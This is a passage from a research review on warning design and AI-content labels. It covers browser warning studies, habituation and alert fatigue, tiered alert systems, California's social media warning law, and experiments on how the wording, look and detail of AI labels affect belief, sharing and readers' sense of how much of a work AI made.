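| Firefox, interruptive | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, interruptive | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, small pop-up | 10 | 9 |
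| None | 10 | 9 |

The lower tier did no better than no warning. The pop-up could take five seconds to appear, and people who were already typing dismissed it by accident. Six of the ten participants missed it at least once.

Internet Explorer's full-screen warning did worse than Firefox's, probably because it resembled a common and less serious warning about websites' security certificates. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it and more likely to ignore it. One said, "Oh, I always ignore those." This matters for AI labels because people can ignore a strong warning when it looks like a weak one. But the two warnings also differed in other ways, and the groups may have too, because participants used the browser they already had.

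In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) collected data on how people responded to more than 25 million full-page warnings in Chrome and Firefox during ordinary browsing. Chrome users bypassed 18% of phishing warnings and 23% of warnings about malware, or harmful software. They bypassed 70% of certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity. Certificate warnings were more common than the other two combined (16.7 million against 6.4 million). They were also more often false alarms, because a harmless site with a badly configured certificate can trigger one.

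Chrome users therefore heeded about four-fifths of phishing and malware warnings, even though the browser showed far more certificate warnings, which most people dismissed. The rates did not change when Akhawe and Felt allowed for browsers that had shown more than one type of warning. This counts against a strong version of the bet, because it suggests that people can widely ignore a frequent warning without also ignoring a more serious one. Still, nobody knows whether people would have heeded phishing warnings more if Chrome had shown fewer certificate warnings.

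Frequency seems to matter within one type of warning. Chrome used the same page for every certificate problem and changed only a short explanation.

| Certificate problem | Share of certificate warnings | Bypassed | Time within which users bypassed about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong site name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

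People bypassed the most common warning most often and fastest, as you would expect from habituation. Surprise could also explain this, because an expired certificate usually appears on a site that used to work normally, whereas a site with an unknown issuer triggers the warning on every visit.

Extra clicks deterred people less than Chrome's designers expected. Bypassing Chrome's malware warning took two clicks and bypassing Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed the warning more often (23% versus 7%). Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once whether to proceed and then click as many times as necessary. A platform that made viewers dismiss two notices before the mayor's video might therefore gain little over using one notice.

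### Do people respond to the message or the interruption?

*Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (Kaiser, Wei and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments on browser warnings adapted for sites that spread false information. In the first experiment, 40 students searched for simple facts, such as the party of Taiwan's premier. They could use either of two named websites, and the researchers attached a warning to the first website. Half saw the warning in the search results, and the others saw a full-page warning after they clicked.

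Students went past the warning in the search results 33 times out of 40, and past the full-page warning 18 times out of 40. Thirteen of the 20 students shown the search-results warning didn't realise they had seen a disinformation warning. Everyone shown the full-page warning noticed it, but only 12 of 20 understood it. Seven thought it was about a virus or some other threat and quickly went back without reading it.

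The second experiment tested eight full-page warnings on 238 online workers. Participants visited another source 86% of the time after a warning, compared with 19% without one. The warning's content made no detectable difference. The least informative warning stated only that the website was dangerous, and people who saw it generally didn't realise that the problem was false information. Liberal participants still visited another source 85% of the time after seeing it, compared with 87% after the most informative warning. The most and least frightening designs also had similar effects.

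The study could have missed a modest difference. The two percentages for liberals come from 120 and 39 showings of the warnings, so the margin of error on the gap between them is about 12 percentage points. Kaiser and colleagues still suggest that people may have been avoiding the inconvenience rather than making an informed decision. They could have tested this better by including an interruption with no warning, such as a blank page with a "continue" button.

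If inconvenience explains most of the effect, a full-screen notice would deter viewers from the harmless cartoon about as much as from the mayor's video. It would be an obstacle but wouldn't convey how risky the content is. The experiment also made turning back unusually easy, because other search results offered the same fact. Someone who has clicked on the mayor's video may not have another source, though in a feed they can scroll past.

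### How warnings wear out

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two reasons why doctors might stop responding to alerts. They may have too many to deal with, or they may become desensitised to an alert they have seen repeatedly. Making lesser AI labels quieter should help with overload, but people could still become desensitised to a full-screen notice if they often saw it or something like it.

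Habituation can spread from one warning to another. Egelman and colleagues describe an earlier study of Microsoft Windows messages in which people began to dismiss warnings without reading them, then did the same with a similar warning in a different situation. Only a more urgent-looking warning regained their attention.

Brain imaging and eye tracking also show attention falling as warnings are repeated. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used both methods while participants viewed security warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention recovered at least partly between days, and it fell less when the warnings changed appearance. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing apps on their own phones heeded privacy warnings less and less, but changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline considerably.

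Cigarette warnings also become less effective over time. Canada and the United States kept their warnings unchanged for most of the 2000s. Hitchman, Driezen and colleagues (2014) found that the warnings lost effectiveness in both countries between 2002 and 2011, although Canada's pictures remained more effective than the American text. Many countries now rotate several warnings or replace them periodically. It is harder to show that novelty alone restores attention, because governments often enlarge the warnings or add pictures when they replace them.

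Viewers learn what each tier means from its label's colour, shape and wording, so if a platform kept changing these to hold attention, viewers would be unable to tell the tiers apart. The platform could keep the colour and wording fixed and vary the movement or layout instead, but it would need to test whether that is enough to hold attention.

### A scale that stayed near the middle

In March 2002, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorism, running from green through blue, yellow and orange to red. The national level was always yellow or orange. Officials used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain to the United States.

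Officials' incentives probably explain much of this. They would have faced severe criticism if they had lowered the level shortly before an attack, but they risked little by leaving it at yellow. Going to red would have disrupted travel and required expensive security measures. Because the two lowest levels were never used, yellow became the normal state and people learned almost nothing from it.

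In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with two kinds of alert, "elevated" and "imminent". These were meant to describe a specific threat and expire on a set date. The threshold was so high that the department issued no alerts in more than four years. In December 2015 it added a lower tier, the bulletin, for more general threats.

AI labels could fail in either way. A platform that fears criticism for missing a deepfake may put almost everything in a middle tier. A platform that sets a very high threshold for its top tier may hardly use it, as has happened with Meta's High Risk labels.

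### Warnings that grow with use

California's *Assembly Bill No. 56* (2025) makes warnings more prominent the longer someone uses social media. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 13 October 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *California AB 56*. Platforms must show a warning that links social media to serious harm to mental health and says nobody has proved it safe for young users. They need not show the warning to anyone they have reasonably determined to be over 17.

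Under *AB 56*, the first warning each day must last at least 10 seconds and fill at least a quarter of the screen, but users can skip it, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. After three hours of use, the same text must fill at least 75% of the screen for at least 30 seconds, and users cannot skip it. It must then reappear at least once an hour. An earlier version of the bill would have made the three-hour warning last 90 seconds, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis.

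A teenager who spends five and a half hours on one platform would see the short warning once and the long one three times, after three, four and five hours. That adds up to

10 + (3 × 30) = 100 seconds,

or 90 seconds if the teenager skips the first warning immediately. Someone who did this every day would see the long warning about 90 times a month.

California's approach is almost the reverse of the idea behind tiered AI labels, because it shows its strongest warning most often to the people who have already seen it most. They will probably soon stop reading it, since the wording never changes. But users can't click past the warning, so it could still work as a forced break, and some might put the phone down. Chatbot laws that require a reminder every three hours also rely on repetition, though for a different purpose.

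### If most posts carry an AI label

Someone who scrolls through 300 posts a day, half of them tagged "AI-generated", would see about 4,500 tags a month. If one post in 1,000 had a full-screen notice, they would see about nine notices in the same month. They would probably stop noticing most of the tags, but they should habituate much less to the notices.

YouTube's prominent label is more vulnerable to habituation because YouTube doesn't reserve it for harmful videos. As realistic AI videos become more common, viewers could see the label many times a day. It also doesn't interrupt them, so viewers who are used to it could easily miss it.

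A rare notice also has to be right. Suppose one post in 1,000 is a harmful deepfake, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of all other posts. Out of 100,000 posts, it would flag 90 harmful deepfakes and 999 other posts. Only

90 ÷ (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

of the notices would be correct. There would also be about ten times as many notices as intended, and viewers would soon learn to dismiss them, as Chrome users did with certificate warnings. Human review could remove most of the false alarms, but it would bring the same delays as Meta's High Risk labels.

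The browser studies suggest that a full-screen notice could still work among thousands of faint tags if it is accurate and looks nothing like them. An enlarged version of the ordinary "AI-generated" tag would repeat Internet Explorer's mistake. If the notice on the mayor's video had its own colour and layout and stated that the mayor never made the announcement, it would be less likely to remind people of the tags they have learned to ignore.

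## How do the wording, look and position of an AI label change belief and sharing?

In most experiments, an AI label makes people slightly less likely to believe a post but hardly changes whether they say they would share it. People connect the label "AI-generated" with the use of AI and "manipulated" with deception, and labels that suggest deception seem to discourage sharing more. The effects of colour, icon and position are less certain, because researchers have usually changed several features at once. Many studies also compared a single label with no label, so they can't show whether people would respond differently to different tiers.

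### What people take the words to mean

In 2023, Ziv Epstein, David Rand and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China about possible label terms. According to MIT Media Lab's *How should AI generated content be labeled*, participants linked "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made using AI, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" most closely with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it.

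Adding "AI" to "manipulated" therefore seems to shift the term's meaning from deception to production. A platform might label ordinary posts "AI-generated" and deceptive ones "AI-manipulated", expecting viewers to take the second label more seriously. These results suggest that many viewers would read both labels as descriptions of how the post was made.

Labels such as "deepfake" and "manipulated" could also sound like an accusation against the person who posted the content, who may only have passed it on. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, notes that Epstein and colleagues' participants took both words to mean that somebody intended to mislead.

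Some terms also change meaning in translation. MIT Sloan reports that Chinese speakers associated "artificial" with human involvement, whereas the word suggests automation in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Rand concludes that researchers need to test labels country by country. Such testing matters even more for tiered labels, because translation could change their order as well as their meaning.

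### Process labels and harm labels on misleading posts

Two experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues tested how a label's wording affects belief and sharing. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some posts had no label, and the rest had the same small banner below the image, with only the wording varied.

The first experiment, in October 2023, had 3,223 American participants and 14 posts. Participants saw either no label or one of four: "AI-Generated", "Artificial" (edited or digitally altered content), "Manipulated" (altered, manipulated or fabricated media) or "False" (media that independent fact-checkers had reviewed).

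The second, that December, had 4,356 participants and 29 posts. This time the researchers built each label from a process statement, a harm statement or both. The process statement was either that the image was "generated using artificial intelligence" or that it was "edited or digitally altered". The harm statement was that the image "could mislead people".

Participants first rated how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. They then did an unrelated task before rating their belief in the post's claims, so any effect on belief had to last through a short delay to be detected.

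In the first experiment, the label "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "AI-Generated" by 0.14. Of the two differences from "AI-Generated", only the one for "Manipulated" was statistically significant.

The second experiment did not show the same advantage for harm labels. Wittenberg and colleagues report the effects of the two combined labels and the average effect of each statement. Readers can use those figures to estimate the effects of the single-statement labels.

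| Label in the second experiment | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| AI-generated | about −0.23 |
| Altered | about −0.17 |
| Could mislead | about −0.21 |
| Altered and could mislead | −0.28 |
| AI-generated and could mislead | −0.34 |

The statements "AI-generated" and "could mislead" each lowered belief by almost the same amount when used alone. Together they lowered it more than either did alone, but by less than the sum of their separate effects. Perhaps readers infer part of each statement from the other, since people who read that AI made an image tend to suspect it is false.

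The "AI-Generated" label lowered willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, but neither effect was clearly different from zero. The other three labels in the first experiment lowered it by an average of roughly 0.19 standard deviations. In the second experiment, the three labels containing "could mislead" lowered it by an average of roughly 0.13. Several of that experiment's effects on engagement were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Harm labels therefore seem to discourage sharing more than process labels do, but the evidence is weaker than the first experiment alone suggests.

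People may share a post they disbelieve because they find it funny or relevant to their lives. Participants rated the process label "AI-generated" 0.65 standard deviations higher than "could mislead" for helping them understand how the image was made.

These experiments come closest to a direct test of tiers that differ in wording. Suppose a platform labelled ordinary posts "AI-generated" and riskier ones "AI-generated and could mislead". On the figures above, the stronger label would lower belief by 0.11 standard deviations more than the weaker one, with a margin of error of about 0.10. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small would need about

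2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.11² ≈ 1,300 people per label.

Wittenberg and colleagues had about 730 participants per label in their second experiment. Most studies of AI labels have far fewer, so they could easily miss a real difference between two tiers. The difference might be larger in a feed where people see both labels and can compare them. Ratings of text and pictorial cigarette warnings differed more when people saw the two side by side.

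### Colour, icon, position and detail

Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, compared ten label designs in an online experiment with 911 people. The designs varied in four ways:

- tone, from an alarming "Deepfake" to a neutral "Made with AI" or wording that did not mention AI;
- icon and colour, from a red warning sign to a plain label with no icon;
- position, either above the image or on it, with some labels covering part of the picture;
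- detail, from a few words to a description of how the image came about.

Each participant saw eight images of politicians or celebrities, four real and four AI-generated or AI-edited. All eight carried the same label, except in a control group that saw no labels.

Every label design made people more likely to think that AI had created or significantly altered the images. "Made with AI" at the bottom right raised this belief the most, by about 0.44 standard deviations compared with no label. The same words with a diamond-shaped icon, placed on top of the image, raised it by 0.42. The two labels had similar effects despite differing in icon and placement, so the wording probably accounts for most of the effect.

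The red "Deepfake" labels conveyed AI use less effectively, even though they were designed to alarm. Some participants thought a deepfake could be made by a human editor, and others found the term outdated. No design separated the colour from the word or the word from the position, so red might have helped with different wording. The main question was whether AI had made the image, whereas Epstein and colleagues' survey suggests that "deepfake" is better at signalling deception. The word could still be useful in a top tier that stands for harm.

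Label design accounted for only about 0.6% of the variation in people's answers. Even the differences Gamage and colleagues found are less certain than they appear, because only 62 to 98 people saw each label and the analysis treated each person's eight ratings as if they came from eight different people.

Trust in the labels followed a different order. Participants gave the highest average rating, 3.44 out of 5, to a detailed label modelled on Content Credentials, a display of a file's origin and edits. It was less effective at telling them that AI was involved, and some said it contained so much information that it was easy to ignore. Gamage and colleagues describe the red "Deepfake content" label as the least trusted, but its average of 3.20 was higher than those of five other designs, the lowest of which was 3.00. These ratings are little evidence that people distrust a label because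 it looks alarming.

*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that people considered more detailed labels more transparent but said they would engage with the images just as much. The content of the image mattered more. People trusted low-stakes images more and were more willing to engage with them. A more detailed label could therefore distinguish a higher tier for people who want to know what AI changed, without discouraging engagement any more than a less detailed one.

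Gamage and colleagues also found no significant effect of labels on intentions to like, comment or share. On a five-point scale, willingness to share averaged 2.18 for labelled political images and 2.23 for unlabelled ones. For entertainment images, it was higher with a label (2.04 against 1.85), but not significantly. The control group had only about 80 people, so the experiment could not rule out a small effect in either direction.

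### What a corner label does to attention

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* tested a label similar to the successful "Made with AI" design from Gamage and colleagues' experiment. Thirty people in a laboratory looked at 240 faces for four seconds each while the researchers recorded their eye movements and the electrical activity of their brains. Half the faces were AI-generated. Some faces had no label, and the others had a small white box at the bottom right reading "Made with AI" or "Made by a human". Half the labels were wrong.

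The label did not measurably change how quickly people first looked at the image. It made their eyes stop on the image more often, but each stop was about 5% shorter, so total viewing time stayed about the same. The number of stops rose by about 4% on AI-generated faces and hardly at all on photographs of real people. That difference may come from the pictures themselves, because the AI faces had pastel backgrounds and smooth skin while the photographs had white backgrounds and grey clothing.

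Even a small label in a corner can change how people look at a picture. The researchers suggest that people divide a fixed amount of viewing time between the label and the content. This is plausible, because the label was far enough from the centre that people had to move their eyes to read it. But the measurements covered the whole image, including the label, so they don't show how long people looked at the label itself.

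If the researchers are right, a longer label in a higher tier would take more time away from the content, especially in a feed where people may look at a post for less than four seconds. That might be acceptable for the mayor's video, since the label would contain the most important fact about it. But the study tested only one design in one position, so it did not compare tiers directly.

### When the label is wrong

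Mislabelled faces produced a slightly stronger brain response than unlabelled ones between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds after the image appeared. Psychologists associate this response, called the P3, with reassessing something in light of new information, and the researchers interpret it as a reaction to the conflict between face and label. They found no clear sign that people worked out the true origin of a mislabelled face, and conclude that viewers have no reliable way to reject a wrong label.

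The evidence for this is weak. The difference in brain response was 0.17 microvolts, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.36, so there may be no difference. The comparison was also with unlabelled faces. Correctly labelled faces would have provided a better test of whether people noticed the error.

The experiment also tells us little about labels on the most convincing deepfakes, because the AI-generated faces it used were ones that people had reliably recognised as AI. In a preliminary study, 169 people rated AI-generated faces from 0 (definitely human) to 100 (definitely AI), and the faces the researchers kept averaged 78. Participants could therefore probably have identified many of them by appearance.

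Gamage and colleagues' experiment provides more direct evidence, because half of its images were real photographs with AI labels. The labels led participants to believe that these photographs were AI-generated too. One participant wrote that the label had raised doubts about photos that had seemed real.

### How much a single label changes

Two large experiments on text measured how much an AI label changes people's opinions and their trust in the content. Each compared one AI label with no label, so they show roughly how large a label's effect is but did not directly test tiers.

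Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Participants read an article in the style of BBC News about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

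The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy, by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It did not measurably change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation online.

A random half of the participants first read a short introduction to generative AI. Wang and colleagues expected this to strengthen the label's effect on perceived accuracy, but the introduction weakened the effect by 0.16 points. Combined with the overall average, this implies that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points without the introduction and 0.08 with it. Perhaps the label seemed less alarming to people who had just read that online news media had started using AI to help produce reports. If so, the effect may already be smaller than it was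 in 2024, when more than half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. However, this was one of several interactions the researchers tested, and it went against their prediction, so the result needs to be replicated.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The researchers chose little-discussed policies so that people would be open to persuasion, and they corrected factual errors in the messages. Some participants were told that an "expert AI model" had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

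The messages shifted opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling the author as AI made a difference of only 0.11 points compared with no label, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed only

1.73 ÷ 9.74 ≈ 18%

of the messages' effect. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it.

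Most participants noticed and believed the AI label. Of those told that AI had written the message, 94.6% believed AI was the author, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. Older participants responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points.

In both studies, an AI label did little to change opinions about a policy. Their results for perceived accuracy differ, which may be because the labels were worded differently. Gallegos and colleagues described the AI as an expert, which could have cancelled out any distrust, while Wang and colleagues named ChatGPT without calling it an expert. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of "AI" from the effect of "expert".

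Other research on persuasion is mixed. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, in which AI and human communicators were equally able to influence attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing intentions. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect. Gallegos and colleagues' messages were factual and well argued, so a label might weaken a poorer argument more.

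Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that deepfakes still influenced viewers who had received a warning, although one might expect a label to do more against a video, which does not persuade through argument in the same way. The finding resembles the continued influence effect, in which people keep relying on information after learning that it is false. Viewers of the mayor's video could accept that the announcement never happened and still feel uneasy about the tap water. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite Clark and Lewandowsky's paper among several that question whether labels undo the harm of AI-generated content.

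The evidence on engagement is also mixed. Gallegos and colleagues and Gamage and colleagues found no change in intentions to engage, but Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies reporting that engagement can fall when content is labeled as AI.

### Can a label make false posts more believable?

In a 2026 experiment published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, AI labels made correct science posts seem less credible and false ones more credible, according to The Debrief. The researchers call this a "truth-falsity crossover effect".

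A label that makes true posts less credible and false posts more credible is worse than one that lowers trust in both. Suppose people rate the credibility of true posts at 4 out of 5 and false ones at 2. If a label lowers both ratings by 0.2, the gap between them is still 2 points, and people can tell true from false as well as before. If it lowers the true posts to 3.8 and raises the false ones to 2.2, the gap shrinks to 1.6, and people are worse at telling them apart.

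Most of the experiments above could not have found such a pattern. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading posts, Gallegos and colleagues removed factual errors from their messages, and Wang and colleagues did not compare true articles with false ones. Gamage and colleagues included real and AI-made images, but their main question was about AI use, not whether a claim was true.

Several explanations are possible, but none fits all the evidence. A label may lend authority to a false post because people think AI is knowledgeable about science, but then it should also have made true posts more credible.

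The label might instead make people less confident in their own judgement of a post, moving all their ratings towards the middle. That would explain both halves of the crossover and the lower accuracy ratings in Wang and colleagues' study. This explanation fits less well with Wittenberg and colleagues' results, where labels lowered belief in misleading posts. It could explain that drop only if people had mostly found the posts believable to begin with.

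The difference between images and text may also help explain why labels reduced belief in false images but not in false science posts. A photograph is evidence that something happened, and people lose that evidence when they learn that AI generated it, whereas who wrote a scientific claim has much less bearing on whether it is true. However, labels have also reduced belief in text. Wittenberg and colleagues describe experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which people rated news headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false.

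The difference may come from the subject. People may doubt that AI can report on today's events, which somebody has to witness, but trust it to summarise established science. This would reconcile the results for headlines with those for false science posts, though it wouldn't explain why true science posts lost credibility. The result could also depend on which posts the researchers chose. To find out, researchers would need to put the same labels on many true and false posts about news and science, in both text and images.

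Several experiments with different materials support the finding that AI labels generally lower belief, so for now the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for a crossover. But the crossover is a reason not to rely on process labels to counter false claims in text. Suppose an AI-written post advises people to boil their tap water to remove lead. Boiling does not remove lead, but an "AI-generated" tag gives readers no specific reason to doubt the advice, and some may trust it more because it came from an AI. A larger tag would have the same problem. A label stating that boiling does not remove lead would correct the claim regardless of who wrote it.

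## Can a label show how much of a work was made by AI?

A label can usually tell readers whether people or AI did most of the work, but nobody has shown that it can convey much finer distinctions. This is partly because readers tend to take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything. Words such as "AI-assisted" reduce that misunderstanding, while pictures can introduce other errors. There is also no agreed way to measure AI's share of a work, so two honest publishers could label the same article differently.

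### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested readers' assumptions in March 2024, in the second experiment of *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. About 3,000 people in the United States and Britain rated how accurate ten news headlines were and how willing they would be to share them. One group saw no labels. The other groups saw the same label on every AI-written headline, and three of those groups first read a definition of the label.

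| What participants read about the label | Effect on ratings compared with no label (six-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No definition | −0.10 |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |
| A journalist chose the topic and AI wrote a first draft | Not significant |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | Not significant |

People who read no definition of "AI-generated" reacted much like people who believed AI had done everything, though the effects are small. Their own explanations of the term gave AI a slightly smaller role. When Altay and Gilardi asked them what it normally means, they agreed most that AI wrote the whole article (5.1 out of 7) but tended to disagree that it chose the topic (3.3). They seem to have imagined an editor giving AI a subject and publishing what it wrote.

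People also reacted about equally to a first draft by AI and to light editing by AI. A platform that gave these two uses separate tiers might get the same response to both. The researchers also reinforced the definitions by quizzing participants on them and then repeating them, which a platform could not do.

A generic "AI-generated" label can mislead people about work that AI only edited, according to *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026), a research summary for an expert group advising the EU's AI Office. The summary argues that labels should reflect how much AI was involved.

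### Words for smaller amounts

A study published in *Journalism* in June 2026 tested labels that indicate different degrees of AI use. Patrick Merle, Erika Schneider and Mitch Krueger showed Americans a short fashion story labelled "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found the story less credible with the "AI-generated" label than with either of the others. On a seven-point scale, credibility averaged 3.85 with "generated", 4.41 with "assisted" and 5.03 with "influenced". The two increases are nearly equal, and the highest and lowest averages differ by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for research on AI labels.

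This is the clearest sign so far that readers can tell three levels of AI involvement apart, but the experiment made this easier by explaining the terms in a footnote under the story. Without the footnote, "influenced" could mean almost anything. The researchers also excluded 53 of their 500 recruits for misremembering which label they had seen, and people who forget a label are unlikely to respond to it. One of the three questions behind the credibility score was whether the story was authentic. Some people may have rated an AI-written story lower on that question because a machine wrote it, even if they didn't doubt its facts.

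The study had no unlabelled version, so it can't show whether the label "assisted" hurts a publisher. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found that it can. In their experiment with 547 people, readers judged messages more harshly both when AI had written them entirely and when a person had written them with AI's help.

### Percentages and highlighted sentences

The most precise label tested so far gives a percentage. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues asked 261 people in Japan to read four texts each and rate the author. The texts included a news report, a diary entry and a letter to a friend in hospital. The researchers then told readers what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They highlighted those sentences and asked for the ratings again.

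The higher the percentage readers saw, the lower they rated the author on measures including trustworthiness, competence and likability. Their comments followed the same pattern. Of the 103 comments complaining that the author had made too little effort, 77 came from people who saw a figure of 50% or more. Of the 183 that called the AI use appropriate or helpful, 125 came from people who saw a lower figure.

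So readers do respond to how much AI contributed. But Nakano and colleagues fitted a straight line through all the percentages, which assumes that each ten-point increase has the same effect. With only 90 evaluations at each percentage, they could not have shown whether readers treat 30% differently from 40%. Participants also reacted differently to the same percentage depending on the text. One doubted the sincerity of an apology letter because AI had contributed 10% of it, while another was untroubled by 10% in a guide to industrial equipment.

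AI had written all the texts, apart from minor corrections, and the researchers picked the highlighted sentences at random. Yet one participant thought the highlighted parts contained more technical terms, and concluded that AI had handled the technical side while the human handled the emotional side. If readers can find a difference that isn't there, they are unlikely to notice when a publisher highlights the wrong sentences.

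These readers learned about the AI only after they had formed an opinion of the author, which may have made them harsher. In an experiment with 1,500 American adults, Long (2025) found that a late disclosure hurt the credibility of health messages more than a disclosure shown with the message. However, the late disclosure also presented the health agency as having been caught.

### Pictures of who did what

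A picture might show both contributions at a glance. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, asked ten designers to invent ways of showing readers how journalists and AI had worked together on an article. The designers produced 69 ideas, 40 of them interactive. Some showed proportions, as pie charts, bars or percentages, and others showed the steps by which the article came about. The researchers turned four ideas into working displays:

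- a short text that named the AI model and described what it and the journalist had done;
- a role-based timeline, with icons of a person and a robot in the order in which each had worked, and an explanation underneath;
- a task-based timeline of the five stages of producing an article, with a sparkle symbol to indicate AI and more detail when the reader hovered over a stage;
- a chatbot with a menu of ready-made questions about the two contributions.

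Thirty-two readers saw every display with mostly human and mostly AI versions of two BBC stories. For the mostly human versions, ChatGPT wrote a new headline and made small style changes. For the mostly AI versions, it wrote the whole article from the headline alone. After each display, readers judged how much of the work the human and the AI had each done.

With all four displays, most readers could tell the mostly human articles from the mostly AI ones. But the role-based timeline made readers overestimate AI's part in the human-led articles. The odds that a reader would rate AI's role as larger were 3.7 times as high with this timeline as with the text display, and 3.5 times as high as with the task-based timeline.

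The icons probably caused this. They show who contributed but not how much, so an AI that wrote only a headline can look like an equal partner of the journalist who wrote everything else. One reader said the roles looked "done half half" until you read the explanation. The role-based timeline also led readers to credit AI with more of the fact-checking, whichever version of the article they read.

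The task-based timeline had the opposite effect on AI-led articles, shifting credit towards people. The odds of a more human judgement were 2.9 times as high as with the text, but the evidence for this second shift is weaker because the range of plausible values includes no effect. Kusters and colleagues suggest that the displays drew attention to different aspects of the work. Readers may have counted stages, and because writing is only one of five, AI can produce nearly every word and still appear to leave much of the job to the journalist. Nine readers also mentioned that they had overlooked the hover feature, so they missed details that might have corrected them.

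Readers apparently didn't notice that the displays had swayed them. They rated all four about equally for showing who had contributed what. They most often ranked the task-based timeline first and the text last, and one reader compared the text to a legal disclaimer. A publisher that chose a display by reader preference could therefore pick one that misleads readers.

Kusters and colleagues call the text the least effective display, mainly because it gave a poorer overview and idea of the individual steps. But it produced neither distortion in readers' judgments of who did most of the work. The chatbot didn't either, but readers found it the hardest to understand and spent over half a minute longer on it. A plain sentence still looks like the safest choice for a tier that has to be understood at a glance.

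### What readers ask for

Readers say they want more detail, but they don't always respond well to it. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave people news articles with either a one-line notice or a detailed one, describing either light or heavy use of AI. The detailed notices listed what AI had done, stated that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

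| | One line, light AI use | One line, heavy AI use | Detailed, light AI use | Detailed, heavy AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 10.4 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 38% | 33% | 22% |

The stated amount of AI use hardly affected trust. It may have affected subscriptions, but the final sample was only 34 people, and the drop in subscriptions from light to heavy AI use amounts to two people in each group. The amount of detail in the notice seems to have mattered more. Readers trusted lifestyle articles significantly less with a detailed notice than with a one-line notice, but the difference was not significant for political articles. Yet 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed notice.

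This complicates tiered labels, because heavy AI use seems to call for a longer explanation than light use. Readers may then react to the length of the notice as much as to the AI. A short notice that expands on request would keep the length constant, and 15 participants suggested something similar.

*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) sketches six disclosure designs based on suggestions from participating readers: a bar or partly coloured page showing AI's percentage, a notice with the key AI steps highlighted, an information button, a statement covering the whole outlet, a stamp for responsible AI use and a "no AI used" label. Few participants made some of these suggestions. Three wanted specifics such as the AI model or the proportion of AI work in each step, and one proposed a notice for articles made entirely by humans.

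Only some of the designs could show how much of a work AI made. A statement that covers a whole outlet would spare readers a notice on every article, but it can't show whether AI wrote a particular article. A stamp certifies the publisher's conduct, regardless of how much AI it used.

The experiment by Nakano and colleagues gives some support to the "no AI used" label. When participants saw a figure of 0%, many praised the author's skill and sincerity. AI had written those texts too, so readers could give an author the same praise when a "no AI used" label is false.

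### One article, three AI shares

A publisher needs to calculate AI's share of a work before showing it on a percentage bar. Suppose a reporter spends six hours researching a story, an AI model turns the notes into a draft in two minutes, and an editor spends 118 minutes rewriting it. The published article has 1,000 words, 700 from the AI and 300 from the editor.

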